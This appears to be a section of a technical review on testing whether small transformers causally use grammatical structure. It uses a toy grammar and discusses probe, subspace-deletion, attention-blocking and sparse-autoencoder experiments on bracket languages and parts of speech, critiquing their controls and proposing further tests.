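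### A test on the toy grammar

In the toy grammar, S becomes A B or B A, A becomes ab or abb, and B becomes aa or ab. After the prefix aba, the first constituent must be ab, which is equally likely to be an A or a B. If it is an A, the final a begins a B, which continues with a or b with equal probability. If it is a B, the final a begins an A, which can continue only with b. A perfect model therefore predicts a as the next token with probability 1/4, the average of 1/2 and 0.

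If the model uses a code for the first constituent's label, setting that code to A should raise the probability to 1/2, and setting it to B should lower the probability to 0. Two other prefixes also end one token into the second constituent, but in each of them the first constituent has a definite label.

| Prefix | First constituent | Normal probability of a | Set to A | Set to B | Label erased |
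|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aba | A or B, equally likely | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| abba | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| aaa | B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The last column assumes that a model without the label treats A and B as equally likely. Erasing the label should have no effect after aba, where the label was already uncertain, so a researcher who tested only that case would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the label.

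An edit could pass this test by acting directly on the score for a, which can be checked using the next token. After abab, the string ends with probability 2/3 and continues with b with probability 1/3. It must end if the first constituent is an A, and is equally likely to end or continue if it is a B. Setting the label to A should therefore raise the probability of an end marker to 1 and leave the probability of a at 0, while setting it to B should lower the probability of an end marker to 1/2.

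The measure of success matters too. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of intervention methods on English syntax, uses the log odds-ratio, which is 0 when an edit has no effect. Setting the label to A after aba changes the odds of a from 1:3 to 1:1, a log odds-ratio of about 1.1. Setting it to B makes the ratio infinite, because the probability of a falls to 0. A score based only on the most likely token would miss this second change, since b is the most likely token before and after it. It's better to compare the whole distribution with the one the grammar predicts.

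The test can show that the model uses something that determines what may follow the first constituent, but not how the model groups the phrases or whether it has symbols corresponding to A and B. Under the equivalent grammar with one symbol each for ab, abb and aa, the edits would amount to replacing ab with abb or aa, and the predicted probabilities after aba would again be 1/2 and 0.

A grammar with only seven strings also poses practical problems. A model could memorise the strings, and only one of the three prefixes has a constituent that must be A and only one has a constituent that must be B. Those two prefixes differ in length, so the difference between their hidden states reflects position as well as label. A larger grammar has many prefixes of the same length for each label. The dynamic programming that computes its next-token probabilities can also compute them with the label fixed,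 by excluding parses that give the constituent a different label.

### Depth in counter languages

The nearest published experiments mostly use brackets. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on balanced strings of a single bracket type and on strings that interleave two, four or six such strings. The interleaved languages aren't context-free, but a program can recognise them with one counter for each bracket type. Each counter goes up at an opening bracket of its type and down at a closing one, so its value is the depth for that type. The models had 64-dimensional hidden states and learned to output the set of tokens that may come next.

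Tiwari and colleagues found that probes, including linear ones, could read the depths from the last layer with high accuracy. They also compiled a known algorithm for the single-bracket language into a transformer and confirmed that their probes detected depth there. As a control, they shuffled the labels, but this is a weak test because no probe can predict shuffled labels in new strings. An untrained network would be a harder comparison, because attention with nearly equal weights already averages the opening and closing brackets so far, which provides much of the information needed to compute the depth.

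They made no causal claim. Singh (2026) took up the causal question in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. He fitted a linear probe for each counter's depth, extracted the most important direction from its weights, and deleted that direction from the final hidden states. In the language with six bracket types, the share of strings that the model got right at every position fell from 100 percent to almost zero. Deleting random directions had no effect.

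The collapse looks more dramatic than it is, because a single error makes the whole string count as wrong. If an edited model got 90 percent of positions right with independent errors, it would get only about 7 percent of 25-token strings entirely right. Singh also reports accuracy per position, which fell much less.

The random directions are a weak control. In 64 dimensions, a random direction overlaps very little with any direction that the output layer uses, so deleting it should do little harm whatever the model represents. A stronger control would delete a direction that carries equally strong information about something the output doesn't need, such as the previous token.

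Singh also made his edit after the transformer's last layer. As he acknowledges, he passed the edited states only through the final linear decoder and did not re-run the transformer. The decoder has to determine whether each type of closing bracket is allowed, which depends on whether that type's depth is above zero, so it probably uses any direction that separates zero from other depths. The result is good evidence that the decoder uses depth-related information. It doesn't show that the model uses a stack, since the decoder needs only a single yes-or-no value per bracket type. Singh takes the collapse as a sign that no other encoding compensates for the loss, but no layers remain after the edit that could compensate. He names edits in the middle of the network as the natural next step.

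### Geometry and attention in bracket languages

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about depth. Their strings mix 20 types of brackets nested up to ten deep, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open (the top of the stack). They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. They measured accuracy on closing brackets whose partner is at least ten tokens back, and the basic models scored between 98.2 and 100 percent.

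They looked for depth, distance and the top of the stack. Depth is the number of open brackets, and distance is the number of links between two tokens in the parse tree, as in Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. They fitted linear probes for depth and distance to the last layer, and read the top of the stack from the attention weights without fitting anything. In the models with 64-dimensional hidden states, the second layer gave the matching opening bracket at least 98 percent of its attention, compared with about 1.3 percent if attention were spread equally.

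They then deleted the probes' subspaces from the hidden states or blocked attention from the closing bracket to its partner. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last row is for four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types or a depth of 18.

| Edit | Change | Same edit at random |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 2 dimensions that encode distance | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| Delete 8 dimensions | −1.5 | −48.5 |
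| Delete 32 dimensions | −45.8 | −75.1 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 | −1.4 |

Deleting the depth direction in the harder languages had no effect. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention link is necessary, but that depth and distance are not, even though they can be decoded.

The probe decoded distance poorly. On strings like those in training, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and their squared error was larger than that of always predicting the average. It isn't very surprising, then, that the model can do without a quantity it encodes so poorly. Depth is a better example of a decodable quantity, with a correlation of 0.67 in the basic model and more accurate probes in the harder languages.

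Most of the disagreement with Singh comes from the difference in tasks. A model has to know whether the depth is zero to decide whether a closing bracket is allowed, but it needs only the type of the most recent unclosed bracket to decide which closing bracket fits. Depth does matter in the language of Sharma and colleagues, because a string can end only at depth zero and must close a bracket at the maximum depth, but their measure scores only the choice of closing bracket. The two studies are consistent if a model uses depth where the output depends on it.

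Comparing a deleted subspace with a blocked attention link is also uneven, because the link carries the type of the opening bracket, which is the answer, while depth and distance would at most help the model find it. Sharma and colleagues add that deleting a direction for the top of the stack from the hidden states does far less harm than blocking the link, and infer that the model uses this information in the attention pattern rather than in the hidden states. That can't be quite right, because attention can affect the output only through the hidden state at the closing bracket, so the opening bracket's type has to be there. Separating 20 types can take 19 directions, so deleting one probably leaves most of the information in place.

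An appendix qualifies the main result further. Attention weights come from comparing a query vector at one position with key vectors at others, and both are linear functions of the hidden states. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They infer that attention probably does use the decodable geometry. If so, deleting the same directions after the last attention layer is too late to have an effect. But they deleted 8 to 32 dimensions without comparing the result with deleting random ones. That comparison matters because removing eight random dimensions from the hidden states had lowered accuracy by 48 points.

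They also swapped hidden states between correct strings and strings in which they had changed the type of an opening bracket. Replacing the state at the closing bracket repaired none of the errors when done before the second attention layer, and all of them when done after it. They point out that the complete repair is automatic, since nothing after that layer draws on any other position. The earlier failure is the informative result, because it shows that the opening bracket's type has not yet reached the closing bracket's position.

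One additional training run used the first layer's attention for the match instead of the second's. In a small experiment on English-like sentences, one run in four split the work of finding the subject between layers, so blocking only the second layer's link didn't prevent it. Anyone who had tested only that run and that link might have concluded that the model didn't use attention to find the subject.

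### Parts of speech and sparse autoencoders

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest published experiment to editing nonterminals. One of its grammars is a small fragment of English. A noun phrase can become an adjective and a noun, for example, and each part of speech becomes one of ten words, so the parts of speech are nonterminals, though only at the lowest level of the tree. The transformer had two blocks and hidden states of 128 numbers, and more than 99 percent of the strings it generated were grammatical.

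They trained sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts each hidden state into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the state from them. Only some latents are active at a time. The training doesn't specify which features to find, but some latents matched parts of speech closely, with a correlation of 0.985 for adjectives and 0.999 for adverbs.

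Menon and colleagues then fixed the adjective latent at each of eleven values, from the negative of its normal maximum to the maximum, and let the transformer generate sentences from its reconstructed states. The mix of parts of speech in the output hardly changed. They got the same result with a second grammar, for arithmetic expressions. There, one latent had a correlation of 0.972 with whether exactly one more expression would complete the string. In their four printed examples, which needed between one and eight more expressions, the model produced the correct number whatever the latent's value.

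This is probably because the autoencoder spread the information across many latents. The autoencoder with the adjective latent kept 128 latents active for each token, equal to the dimension of the hidden state, so the other latents could easily have contained enough information to identify the word.

Menon and colleagues then trained new autoencoders with an added loss term that penalises any difference between the output for a mixture of two tokens' latents and the same mixture of their outputs. Raising the new adjective latents clearly made nouns more common, as the grammar requires after an adjective. Raising the verb latents made verbs rarer, since a verb can't follow a verb. The added term changes the autoencoder but not the transformer, so the earlier failure was due to the choice of latents, not to the transformer not using parts of speech.

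The method worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In this grammar, what can follow these words doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, whereas what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The new training produced no latents for nouns and no interpretable latents for brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues argue that their loss favours features that act through the feed-forward network over ones that act through attention. When they let the edit of an adjective latent act only through the second block's feed-forward network, the predictions were almost identical to those under the full edit, but when they let it act only through attention, the predictions barely changed from the unedited ones.

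The added loss term selects latents for their effect on the output, so the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe is possible here too. The generated sentences also became much less grammatical as soon as the edits had an effect. Even a perfect edit would have caused this, because Menon and colleagues held the latent fixed at every token. If the edit worked, the model would write a noun, treat that noun as an adjective, and write another noun. The drop in grammaticality therefore need not mean, as they suggest, that correlated features are hard to separate. Editing the latent at a single token and comparing the model's next-token distribution with the grammar's would distinguish a successful edit from a damaging one.

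### From brackets to hidden symbols

A short search of preprints found no published experiment that changes a model's representation of a nonterminal above the lowest level, though it could easily have missed one. The available substitutes are experiments on brackets and parts of speech, and neither captures what makes an ancestor label difficult.

Depth is a poor stand-in for a label. It is the number of open constituents, so it is more like the boundary labels, and a program can compute it by counting. The type of the last open bracket is a better stand-in because it restricts what can come later, just as an A in the toy grammar requires a B beside it. But the opening bracket shows its type, so a model can copy it from there with a single attention link. In the cfg3 grammars, no token shows the label of a level-2 constituent. The model has to infer the label from about 100 tokens, and often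 can't determine it until the end. A word's part of speech, like a bracket's type, is visible in the token itself.

A proper test would therefore need a code for an inferred symbol, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) found such codes. They trained a five-layer GPT-2-style model on strings of 32 tokens from a random layered grammar in which every symbol expands into exactly two. They then reversed the usual probe, which predicts labels from hidden states, and used regression to express each hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for the value of each of the 63 symbols in the tree. After the first layer, the state at the second token of a pair encodes the pair's parent. After the second layer, the state at the fourth token encodes the symbol above all four. The pattern becomes less tidy in the deeper layers.

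An edit would use these vectors because they describe how the state changes with the label. To replace one symbol with another, we would subtract the old symbol's vector and add the new one's. The exact next-token probabilities for the edited tree would be easy to calculate, since every string has the same tree shape.

Cagnetta and Acevedo also found that a symbol's code persists at later tokens. In the third layer, the states at tokens 5 to 7 still contain the code for the symbol above tokens 1 to 4. An edit at token 4 alone might therefore leave copies intact at later positions, and a null result would mean little unless the researcher had edited those copies too.

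They did delete features, but only in language models trained on ordinary text. They measured how this changed the similarity between hidden states at different positions, not how it changed the models' predictions. Deleting one long-lasting feature reduced the similarity by 3 to 13 percent, while deleting a short-lived one made almost no difference. Removing something that two vectors share makes them less similar whether or not the model uses it, so this experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the feature.

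Allen-Zhu and Li's idea that models fetch partial results through attention between the ends of constituents can also be tested. A researcher could block those attention links in the trained models, as Sharma and colleagues did for brackets, and as a control block an equal number of links of the same length between other tokens. If the idea is right, blocking the links between constituent ends should damage the models' predictions far more than the control does, and probes should no longer find the parent's label in the layers above.
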